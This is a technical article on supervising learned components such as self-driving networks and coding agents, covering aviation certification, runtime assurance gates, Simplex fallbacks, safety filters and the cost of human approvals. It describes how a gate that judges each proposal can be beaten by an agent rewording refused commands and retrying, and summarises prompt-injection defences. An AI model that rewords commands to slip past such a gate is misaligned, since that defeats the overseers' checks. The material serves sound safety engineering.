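# Human and higher-level control over learned components in larger systems, and what it costs in capability

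## What it means to put a learned component under supervision

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Examples include a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands and a language model that edits a company's source code. Engineers who don't want such a component to have final control place it under a supervisor, which has the authority to limit, replace or refuse the component's actions. The supervisor may be a fixed rule, an ordinary program, another model or a person. An override occurs when the supervisor blocks or replaces an action the component proposed.

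In a car steered by a neural network, the network receives an image of the road many times a second and outputs a steering angle. A conventional program compares the car's path with the edges of the lane and brakes if the car is about to leave it. That program is a supervisor, and so is a driver who can take the wheel. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent might receive a bug report, open files, change code and run the tests. A setting that blocks its access to the customer database is one supervisor, and a colleague who must approve the change before it reaches users is another. A program that only records the agent's commands does not supervise it unless someone can act on the record in time.

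The two cases differ in ways that affect nearly every design choice. A steering error does its damage within seconds and can't be undone, whereas a bad edit stays in a separate copy of the code until someone merges it. But staying in the lane is a goal that is easy to state and measure, while repairing a bug correctly is hard to state or measure.

The arrangement is older than machine learning. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to human supervisory control of partly autonomous machines. In Sheridan's later definition, reproduced in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the operator intermittently gives a computer goals, constraints and plans, and a subordinate robot carries out the task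 with its own sensors. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found jobs of this kind in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and urban transit. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, built a system in which the person handled the unpredictable portions of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. Learned components often reverse this division. In the car, the network handles what nobody can write down in advance, such as how a road looks in rain or low sun, and the supervisor handles the part that can be written as a rule.

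### Why ordinary certification does not fit

The difficulty is easy to see in civil aviation, which has detailed written rules for safety software. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, a developer must show that a program does what its requirements demand and nothing else. The developer traces every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement. Testers then derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody intended. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes the purpose as showing that there are "no surprises".

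Each of these steps fails for a neural network. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the example of a program that recognises runways. No text can list every way a runway may look in all weathers and through imperfect sensors, so developers supply millions of images and rely on training to complete the specification. Training produces a long arithmetic expression, and no single weight in it implements a requirement the way a line of code does. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour by the usual activities,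 but they describe methods that prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged.

Aviation regulators accept that the usual assurance methods do not fully suit learned components. In a research plan, the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls low-level tracing and repeatable testing "not appropriate or feasible" for many AI technologies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific aviation directors in September that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully through the usual flow of requirements. Part of the remedy is evidence about how the component was developed. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes guidelines that EASA wrote with the company Daedalean, centred on a runway detector. Under these guidelines, the data should be traceable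 to its origins and cover the intended operating conditions, training should be repeatable, and the finished model should meet its performance targets.

In aviation, developers can use such evidence to get a learned adviser approved, but there is no agreed way to use it alone to get approval for a learned component whose error could bring down an aircraft. Aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft will at first cover only levels C and D, that its committee has not agreed on A or B, and that EASA will initially accept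 no learned items at A or B. They gave mid-2026 as the planned release, but *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of learned agents for engineering work, still lists the standard as in development. EASA's own rules are also unfinished. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency's first proposal, from November 2025, was still awaiting responses to public comments in September 2026.

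### Bounding behaviour from outside

Engineers leave the inside of the network as it is and limit what it can do to the rest of the system. In a demonstration by Cofer's team, a network used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the steering followed that estimate. Separate monitors calculated the same distance by satellite positioning, by conventional image processing that looks for the painted line, and by adding up measured accelerations. A selector picked the monitor with the highest confidence, and a small program, which the team generated together with a proof of its correctness, ordered the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. The team then deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer showed only a few runs and gave no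 failure rate, so the demonstration establishes that the design can work but not how often it does.

The aim, in the words of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is "to constrain its operational authority": the learned controller acts freely only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe continue to hold. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give this a mathematical form. They consider a gate between a learned component and a machine. Before each step the gate draws up a set of actions that it will allow. If the component proposes something outside the set, a fallback controller (a simple, verified controller) takes over. Call an action unsafe if it would break the safety requirement or leave the fallback unable to recover. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be upper limits on the chance,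 at each step, that the allowed set contains an unsafe action, and let η be the chance that the proof behind the fallback fails. Over n steps,

P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ + η.

The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the learned component, so the bound still holds if the developer retrains the component or swaps it for a hostile one mid-run. The component affects only how well the system performs.

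The result holds only if every action passes through the gate and the gate certifies its whole set of allowed actions at once. Many gates instead judge each proposal as it arrives, and Wan and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and the component may try again after each refusal. If the gate's errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after ten tries and 92 per cent after fifty. A coding agent that rewords a refused command until it passes would exploit this even if it was not designed to be hostile. If the gate makes the same error on every version of a proposal, retrying does not raise the chance of getting through.

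Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the component they guard. They plausibly can for the taxiing aircraft, because satellite positioning measures its distance from the centre line without learned vision. This is less clear for the coding agent, because judging whether an edit is correct can be as hard as writing it, and automated tests cover only the cases someone thought to test.

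### Where control can act

A supervisor can act at five points, and most real systems combine several of them.

| Point of control | Network that steers a car | Agent that edits code |
|---|---|---|
| What the component may touch | The network can turn the wheel but has no link to the door locks | The agent can write to one project folder and holds no password for the customer database |
| Each proposed action | A program reduces any steering angle too sharp for the current speed | A program inspects each command and refuses to delete files outside the project |
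| The state of the whole system | A program watches the distance to the lane's edge, whatever the cause of the drift | A program watches spending and outgoing traffic and ends the session at a limit |
| The finished result | Engineers replay recorded drives before they release a new version | Tests and a reviewer examine the change before it joins the main code |
| Which cases reach a person | The car alerts the driver when the image looks unlike the training images | The agent pauses for approval before it publishes a release |

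Limits on what the component is allowed to access apply before it proposes anything, and they don't require judging individual actions. Other kinds of control also depend on them, since a component can bypass a check on its commands if it has another way to run them. However, these limits block harmless actions along with harmful ones. For example, a component with no access to a database can't run even a harmless query on it.

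Checking each action requires a way to predict its effects. Monitoring the system's state requires only measuring the relevant quantity, but it detects problems later, so it must intervene while there is still a safety margin. Cofer lists two other things to monitor, the component's inputs and its internal state. These monitors can warn that an image is unlike the training data, or that the network's activity matches a pattern that tends to accompany poor performance.

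Checking a component's finished result leaves it free while it works, which suits tasks that remain reversible until the check. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools in approved aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on that output unverified in safety work, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For the car, checking the finished result comes too late to prevent a collision and can only improve the next version.

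Supervision also takes people's time. EASA classes systems by the human role. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June extends to level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable means of override and recovery.

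### What supervision takes away and what it adds

Supervision reduces capability partly by forbidding some useful actions along with harmful ones. A car that may never cross a solid line will wait behind a broken-down van, and an agent without internet access cannot download a library it needs.

Supervision also takes time. The agent stands idle until somebody answers its request, and the car slows while a program checks its position. A small delay can sometimes prevent a larger one. Cofer's design can order the aircraft to slow down because a lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Cofer lists minimising unnecessary stops on the runway among the safety requirements, along with staying on the pavement.

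Then there are the cases in which the component was right and the supervisor overruled it. Some of these come from careless design, but Wan and colleagues prove that others are unavoidable. Imagine two situations that look alike to the gate, one in which an action is useful and safe and one in which it is unsafe. Write a for the highest chance that the gate allows an unsafe action, u for the chance that it allows the useful action when that is safe, and d for how far the gate's evidence differs between the situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully distinct). Their inequality then amounts to

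u ≤ a + d.

If the evidence is identical and the designer tolerates a 1 per cent risk, the gate can allow the useful action at most 1 per cent of the time. If d is 0.5, the ceiling rises to 51 per cent. Changing the threshold only trades a against u. To improve both, the designer has to give the gate better evidence, such as a second sensor on the car or a record of whether a backup exists for the folder the agent proposes to delete.

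The fourth drawback of supervision is the effort it takes. To guard one steering function, Cofer's team needed three position monitors, a monitor for the network's confidence, a selector and a decision program. When the supervisor is a person, the effort is attention, which declines when most approval requests are harmless (approval fatigue).

Supervision also brings two gains. The first is that it can allow the use of a component that would otherwise be excluded. Cofer wrote in 2020 that current verification methods essentially preclude learned components in safety-critical aerospace, and his architecture is an attempt to make their use possible. For such a function, the supervised component should be compared with no learned component at all, and even a heavily restricted one may be better. The gain can include safety, since EASA holds that some AI applications allow safety improvements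 that conventional methods could not achieve. It can also continue after approval. One aim of the ASTM standard for bounding the flight of unmanned aircraft, which Cofer's team drew on, is to let manufacturers update the complex part without recertifying the vehicle.

The second gain is that a supervisor catches errors, so the whole system can do a task better than the component alone. When a test fails, for example, the coding agent returns to its mistake and may correct it. This works only if the supervisor does not fail in the same cases as the component. *GURU* draws on experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the backup to a different design. Likewise, a second copy of the same language model, set to review the agent's edits, may miss the errors the agent makes.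 A test suite or a satellite position fails for different reasons than the model does, which can matter more than how capable the supervisor is.

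## How to measure what supervision costs

The measured loss in capability from supervision depends heavily on what the designer compares the supervised system with. Suppose a car steered by a neural network covers a route in 20 minutes without a supervisor, partly by crossing solid lines to pass stopped vehicles. The fastest possible trip that never crosses a solid line takes 23 minutes. With a lane-keeping program supervising it, the car takes 27 minutes.

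Supervision has made the trip seven minutes longer. Three of those minutes are lost because the best course of action breaks a rule the system must keep. The other four are lost because the supervisor blocks, delays or changes actions that the rule permits. For example, the supervising program might brake whenever the car comes near a line it was not going to cross. Better sensors or a better program can reduce the four minutes, but only whoever sets the rule can reduce the three.

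A designer also needs to know how the job was done before. For example, a human driver who follows the same rule might take 25 minutes.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The unsupervised component | Both costs together | 27 − 20 = 7 minutes |
| The best rule-keeping performance | The cost of the supervisor | 27 − 23 = 4 minutes |
| The method in use before | Whether the new system is an improvement | 27 − 25 = 2 minutes slower |

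Subtracting the four minutes from the seven gives the time lost to the rule only if the unsupervised network drives about as well as a car can be driven. If the network took 24 minutes because it kept missing turns, the subtraction would give minus one minute, which would reflect the network's poor driving rather than the effect of the rule.

### Which baseline researchers use

Published results often use only one of these baselines. Much of the research concerns safety filters, programs that check each proposed action and change it only if it would lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) compares the filtered component with the same component unfiltered, and so bounds both costs together:

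J(filtered) ≥ J(unfiltered) − [√2 · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²] · √δ.

Here J is the component's expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. ε is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the component's usual behaviour, and δ limits how far the filter shifts the component's choices. The bound on lost reward is smaller for a filter that interferes less, but it is too loose to estimate the actual loss. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the component can collect at most 100 in total, but if ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the formula allows a loss of about 1,400.

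*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses the second baseline, the best policy among those that satisfy the same safety condition. A conventional filter makes the smallest possible correction at every step, but these corrections can add up to more than necessary, because an action that needs no correction now may lead to a state that needs several large ones later. However, the paper compares total correction, and a filter that corrects little can still make a trip much longer.

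A supervisor can in principle enforce a rule without reducing capability any further than the rule itself does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter, meaning one that blocks few actions beyond those the rule forbids, does not lower the best long-run task performance that a learned component can reach under the rule.

Outside small problems, nobody knows exactly how well a component could perform while following the rule, but one way to estimate this is to train a component with the rule built in. In an experiment in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), a controller trained under the safety constraint stayed safe in every test and did the task at a lower total cost than learned controllers with a filter added afterwards. Some of the gap may come from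 the training methods, which also differed. Since a better rule-following controller might still exist, this kind of estimate can understate the performance lost to the supervisor.

The third baseline can be a larger model instead of a person. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, compares drafts that a small model wrote and a reviewer checked with drafts that a larger model wrote alone. No error escaped in either arm across 20 sets of documents, but the small model with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The two arms' error rates could differ in a larger trial, but a designer who had compared the small model only with and without review would have missed the cheaper option.

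### Completion rates and approvals

Supervision can prevent an agent from finishing tasks, and it interrupts the people who must approve the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of each effect. Researchers run the agent on a set of tasks and count the actions in each task that need a person's approval. The task completion rate, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent finishes correctly with at most k approvals each. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals across the tasks it finishes.

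Suppose two agents attempt the same 200 tasks. Agent A finishes 140 with no approval, 16 more with one approval each, and 12 more with three each. Agent B asks for approval twice on every task and finishes 170.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR@0 | 140 / 200 = 70% | 0% |
| TCR@1 | 156 / 200 = 78% | 0% |
| TCR@2 | 78% | 170 / 200 = 85% |
| Completion rate with unlimited approvals | 168 / 200 = 84% | 85% |
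| Approval load | 16 × 1 + 12 × 3 = 52 | 170 × 2 = 340 |

Agent B finishes two more tasks but needs 288 more approvals. If each approval takes a minute, the two extra tasks require nearly five more hours of someone's attention.

These measures came from a criticism of earlier research on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in an email or web page. Some defences label data from untrusted sources and block any action that those data might have influenced. In evaluations on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, such defences had reduced task completion by up to 30 per cent. Kolluri and colleagues point out that these evaluations allowed the defended agent no approvals and compared it with an undefended agent that could act as if a person had approved everything. In the example above, this would mean comparing Agent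 A's 70 per cent with Agent B's 85.

Undefended agents often need many approvals. GitHub's coding assistant, for instance, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user before using others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

The figures that Kolluri and colleagues report for GPT-5 on AgentDojo show how much the comparison matters. They tested a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action, and a defended agent called FIDES that needs it only when an action fails a check on where its data came from. By the older method, FIDES completes 57.1 per cent of tasks against the basic agent's 72.3, a loss of 15 points. With no approvals for either, the basic agent falls to 35.1 per cent and FIDES is 22 points ahead. With unlimited approvals FIDES reaches 78.9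 per cent, still ahead by almost 7 points. (An agent that the same researchers designed to plan around the security rules did better still.)

Supervision can still reduce capability in a fair comparison. With the older model GPT-4o and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed 56.3 per cent of tasks and the basic agent completed 72.2 per cent. FIDES also had a lower approval load, 7.8 against 59.4, but partly because it finished fewer tasks and the load counts only finished ones. The load should therefore be read alongside the completion rate.

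The older baseline is also defensible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, although they also interrupt more often. For people who would have switched approvals off, the undefended agent does complete tasks at the unlimited rate with almost no interruptions, but they give up safety. A designer should find out how people would use the unsupervised system before deciding which of its figures to compare.

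### What a count of approvals misses

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every request. This is plausible only when the work is going well, so they count approvals only on finished tasks. In most failed runs, their agents kept trying actions that the checks blocked, and a person would soon have stopped them. But requests on failed tasks still take users' time. Agent B also asks twice on each of the 30 tasks it fails, so its users face 400 requests rather than 340.

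The count also gives equal weight to a glance at a file name and a careful reading of a long contract. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they use and whether the system recovers. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, includes a score for whether an agent asks for authorisation at sensible moments or for trivial actions.

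A designer can also fix the quality of the result and ask how much human review it takes to get there. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this with 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and the system sent the low-confidence verdicts to a clinician. If c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the reliability of the whole system is

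R = c · a + (1 − c) · h.

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2 per cent of cases and the second 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. The difference depends on how well an agent's confidence score identifies its wrong verdicts. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 cases wrong, and clinicians review each agent's 30 least confident verdicts and correct every error they see. If 15 of the first agent's errors are among those 30, the system ends with 95 correct cases. If the second agent's confidence scores are no better than chance, only about 6 of its errors are among the 30, and the system ends with about 86 correct cases.

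Chatrath and colleagues add two precautions for any such measurement. The designer should choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, since a threshold tuned to the test cases will look better than it is. If nobody has reviewed the cases, h is an assumption, and the designer should report the lowest h at which the system still meets its target.

Saved runs are enough for this kind of test only if review happens after the agent has finished. If a supervisor blocks an action partway through a run, the agent does something else, and the saved run no longer shows what would happen. The designer then has to run or simulate the agent with the supervisor in place.

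### Whether a check pays

A designer often has to decide on a single check, such as a program that inspects each command before it runs. The check is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs. For each action, that condition is

p · d · H > f · (1 − p) · L + c.

On the left, p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions the check blocks), and H is the size of the harm. On the right, f is the false-block rate (the share of harmless, useful actions the check blocks), L is the value lost with each false block, and c is the cost of reviewing one action. If a law or contract fixes the rule, f should count only actions the rule permits, because any check would have to block the others.

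Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful, the check catches 90 per cent of these, and each would cost $10,000. The check wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless actions at $20 each, and a review costs $0.50, or 30 seconds of somebody paid $60 an hour. Then

- harm prevented: 0.001 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $9.00 per action
- cost: 0.02 × 0.999 × $20 + $0.50 = $0.90 per action

The check prevents ten times as much harm as it costs. It would still break even if only one action in 10,000 were harmful, or if it caught only 9 per cent of the harmful ones, so the designer does not need precise estimates of either rate. The review cost, c, matters more. If the reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a code change, c is $20 and the check loses money, spending $20.40 to prevent $9 of harm.

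*The Checking Problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to regulated firms. When a tool copies fields out of documents, checking its output takes much less effort than producing it, so the tool is worth using even if people review everything. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, and the tool is then not worth using.

The condition applies separately to each kind of action, which often makes supervision much cheaper. In the example, 900 of the thousand actions might only read files and carry almost no risk, while the other 100 change something and are harmful one time in a hundred. Checking only those 100 costs about $90, compared with about $900 for all thousand, and prevents the same $9,000 of harm.

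The same comparison of cost and harm prevented applies to each additional check. After the first check, only about one in 10,000 of the actions that get through is harmful. A second check with the same figures would cost 90 cents per action and prevent about 92 cents of harm, but only if it catches 90 per cent of what the first one missed. If it tends to miss the same things, it costs more than the harm it prevents.

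Whether to check matters little near the break-even point, where checking and skipping take about the same expected time. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers knew the error rate and how much time checking would take. Almost every one checked either everything or nothing, and they switched near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a full check took 27 minutes, skipping it lost an expected 30 minutes, and 54 per cent of the reviewers checked every line.

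The estimates used in the test can be poor. People may disagree about which actions are harmful, so p depends on who labels them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent while playing different kinds of reviewer. It called 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one.

The catch rate, d, isn't fixed either. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further request, down to a floor of 20 per cent. When the system sent 64 per cent of actions to this reviewer, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57 per cent did. Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation shows how extra review could let more dangerous actions through, but not how often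 it does. In the example above, if d fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the harm prevented would fall from $9 to $2 per action. The check would still be worth its cost there, but not for actions that are harmful only once in 5,000.

Organisations can measure d directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding wrong but harmless proposals to the reviewer's queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the paper would class the agent as working without step-by-step approval, regardless of its settings.

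### What the calculation leaves out

The first omission is rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent has taken 200,000 actions without a disaster that would cost $50 million. By a standard statistical rule, that record is consistent with a chance of up to about 3 in 200,000 per action, so the expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to about $750 per action, a range too wide to be useful. An average also treats a thousand losses of $10,000 as equal to one loss of $10 million, although the single loss may bankrupt the firm. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow a separate limit on the chance of a severe event or on the average loss in the worst cases. Hsu and colleagues set minimum conditions that the agent must pass however well it performs on average.

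The test also treats each action separately. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one harmful action. The check reduces this to about 10 per cent if its misses are independent. But a check may always catch nine kinds of error and never catch a tenth. An agent that makes the tenth kind of error in 50 files does $500,000 of damage, and nothing alerts anyone after the first error. The catch rate also falls if the agent can reword a refused command and try again, as Wan and colleagues showed for gates whose errors are independent.

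*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates these repeated chances of failure from cascades, in which one error influences several later events. For example, an agent might write the wrong currency into a settings file and then make 50 payments that rely on it. Each payment looks normal when checked. H for the original edit has to include all 50 payments, so an early action in a long task can justify a more expensive check than an identical action at the end.

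Accountability is harder to express in money. The organisation that runs the agent usually estimates H and L, and it may leave out harm to people who never agreed to the agent's use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that such people need notice, a way to contest what happened and an institution that answers for it, because an agent can complete its task and still violate someone's rights. Hsu and colleagues require a named owner for every agent a bank deploys, and they class regulatory filings as irreversible actions with legal effect. A bank may therefore want a person to approve each filing even when the expected loss is less than the review costs.

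## Switching to a simpler, verified controller

In vehicles and other machines, engineers often add a fallback controller that takes over before the learned component can do irreversible harm, so they don't need to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines. Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

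*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or exceeds a time limit, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, and the slow program sets a limit on how long the whole job can take.

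A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha therefore gives the command "the benefit of doubt" as long as the machine will still be in a state from which the fallback can recover. The same reasoning covers components that are not software. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump must stay safe whatever the patient does. The reasoning also extends to office work. In *GURU*, a validated solver is the fallback for the learned agents, and a set of rules determines which is used.

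### The switching condition

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. At each time step:

1. The learned controller reads the machine's state and proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that would follow.
3. If the fallback could keep the machine safe from that predicted state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over at once, while the machine is still in a state it can handle.

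Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the condition precisely. Let R be a set of states, none of them unsafe, such that whenever the fallback acts from a state in R, the next state is also in R. Let s be the current state, a the proposed action and f(s, a) the state that follows. The decision module switches to the fallback if

f(s, a) is not in R.

The machine starts in R, and every action that the module accepts or the fallback takes keeps it there. It therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however badly the learned controller behaves. This proof assumes that the designer has worked out R correctly, that the prediction is accurate and that the switch happens on time.

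For a car whose fallback simply brakes, R contains the states in which the car can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. If the car travels at speed v, the fallback takes a time t to act and then brakes at a rate b, the distance it needs is

D = v · t + v² / (2b).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the decision module must switch no later than 50 metres from the obstacle. Switching at 60 metres would add a margin for sensor errors, but would also override the learned controller in cases where it was about to brake or steer around the obstacle itself.

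### What a cautious fallback costs

Most cars can brake harder than 5 m/s² on a dry road. If the designer could rely on 8 m/s², the car would need 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. Suppose cars 5 metres long follow one another at 20 m/s, each keeping its full stopping distance from the one ahead. With 50-metre gaps, each car takes up 55 metres of road, so about 1,310 pass each hour. With 35-metre gaps, 1,800 pass each hour, so the weaker fallback lets 27 per cent fewer cars through.

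The rule requires a car to always be able to stop before an obstacle. A car that can actually brake at 8 m/s² can follow this rule with a gap of 35 metres, so the supervisor adds the other 15 metres. That extra distance depends on what the designer could verify about the brakes, and the learned controller has no influence on it. The rule may also be stricter than necessary, because it assumes the car ahead could stop instantly. If that car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least another 25 metres while stopping, and a follower that brakes at 5 m/s² needs a gap of only 25 metres.

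In general, R is smaller than the safe set, which contains every state from which some controller could avoid failure forever. A car 40 metres from an obstacle may be able to swerve around it, but a fallback that can only brake at 5 m/s² cannot. The more of the safe set R leaves out, the less permissive the supervisor is. A better fallback therefore gives the learned controller more freedom, even if the fallback never has to act.

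Designers can widen the region in which an uncertified controller may operate by improving the proof for an existing fallback or by using several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses several fallbacks for mobile robots that follow a path. While the robot runs, the system works out which states each verified controller can recover from in the present conditions, and it switches among the controllers to widen the region. The Boeing 777 is a conservative example. Sha describes its normal flight controller as new and complex, and its secondary one as based on control laws that Boeing had developed for the 747 and that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

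### When to hand control back

In the original design, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. That is reasonable when an engineer is testing new software, but in daily use it can defeat the system's purpose or even be unsafe. Phan and colleagues applied the method to an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed after an excessive dose, so the most the fallback can do is turn off the pump. That protects against low blood sugar, but a patient left without insulin would soon have dangerously high blood sugar.

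If the decision module hands control back as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, the learned controller may trigger another override a moment later. To prevent this for the pancreas, Phan and colleagues have the module simulate the learned controller for ten steps and hand back control only if no override would occur. For a small simulated rover, the module waits until the rover has extra distance from obstacles. At full speed, the rover's fallback takes over when the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to an obstacle, and the learned controller regains control only at 0.81 metres. Neither method weakens the guarantee, because the original switching condition applies again from the next step.

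Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, measured how much the decision to return control to the learned controller matters. In a driving simulator, they paired a learned controller that steered from camera images with a slower autopilot as the fallback. One arrangement switched to the fallback and never switched back. A second could switch back whenever the learned controller had the better score for the next step, based on expected speed minus the estimated chance of collision. Their own design, Dynamic Simplex, used the same score to switch to the fallback. Before switching back, it simulated 500 possible futures with changing weather, traffic and sensor faults, and subtracted a penalty for repeated switching. The table gives the median travel time in seconds, with the number of failed runs out of 30 in brackets.

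| Track | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | One-way switch | Two-way, next-step score | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none finished (30) | 253 (0) | 251 (0) | 129 (2) | 152 (1) |
| 2 | 92 (1) | none finished (30) | none finished (30) | 108 (0) | 111 (0) |
| 3 | 291 (1) | 607 (0) | 565 (1) | 427 (1) | 362 (0) |
| 4 | 85 (0) | 186 (0) | 146 (0) | 117 (0) | 106 (0) |

The one-way switch made trips 94 per cent longer on track 3 and 72 per cent longer on track 4 than they were under the learned controller. Dynamic Simplex made them about 25 per cent longer on both tracks. Only part of that increase is a drawback of the rule, since the learned controller had many collisions on track 3.

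The next-step score looks nearly as good in this table, but the researchers then covered the centre camera at a random moment in each run. Over the four tracks, the arrangement that used this score failed in 33 of 120 runs, against 6 for Dynamic Simplex, because it too readily handed control back to a controller whose camera was covered.

These results compare ways of switching and do not demonstrate a verified system. A neural network estimated the chance of collision, and the autopilot failed every run on track 2. The researchers intend for designers to add a proven switching condition in real vehicles.

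### Whether to retrain on overrides

Designers can also learn from overrides where the learned controller is weak. Phan and colleagues use this information in Neural Simplex, which retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, but the system only simulates one step of each and heavily penalizes any that would have led to an override. As with Wan and colleagues' gate, retraining does not require a new proof of safety.

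They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs and kept control for about 156 steps in each, or 16 seconds. To measure the effect of retraining, they then tested the learned controller without supervision from 1,000 starting points:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Controller proposed an action that called for an override | 100 | 8 |
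| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
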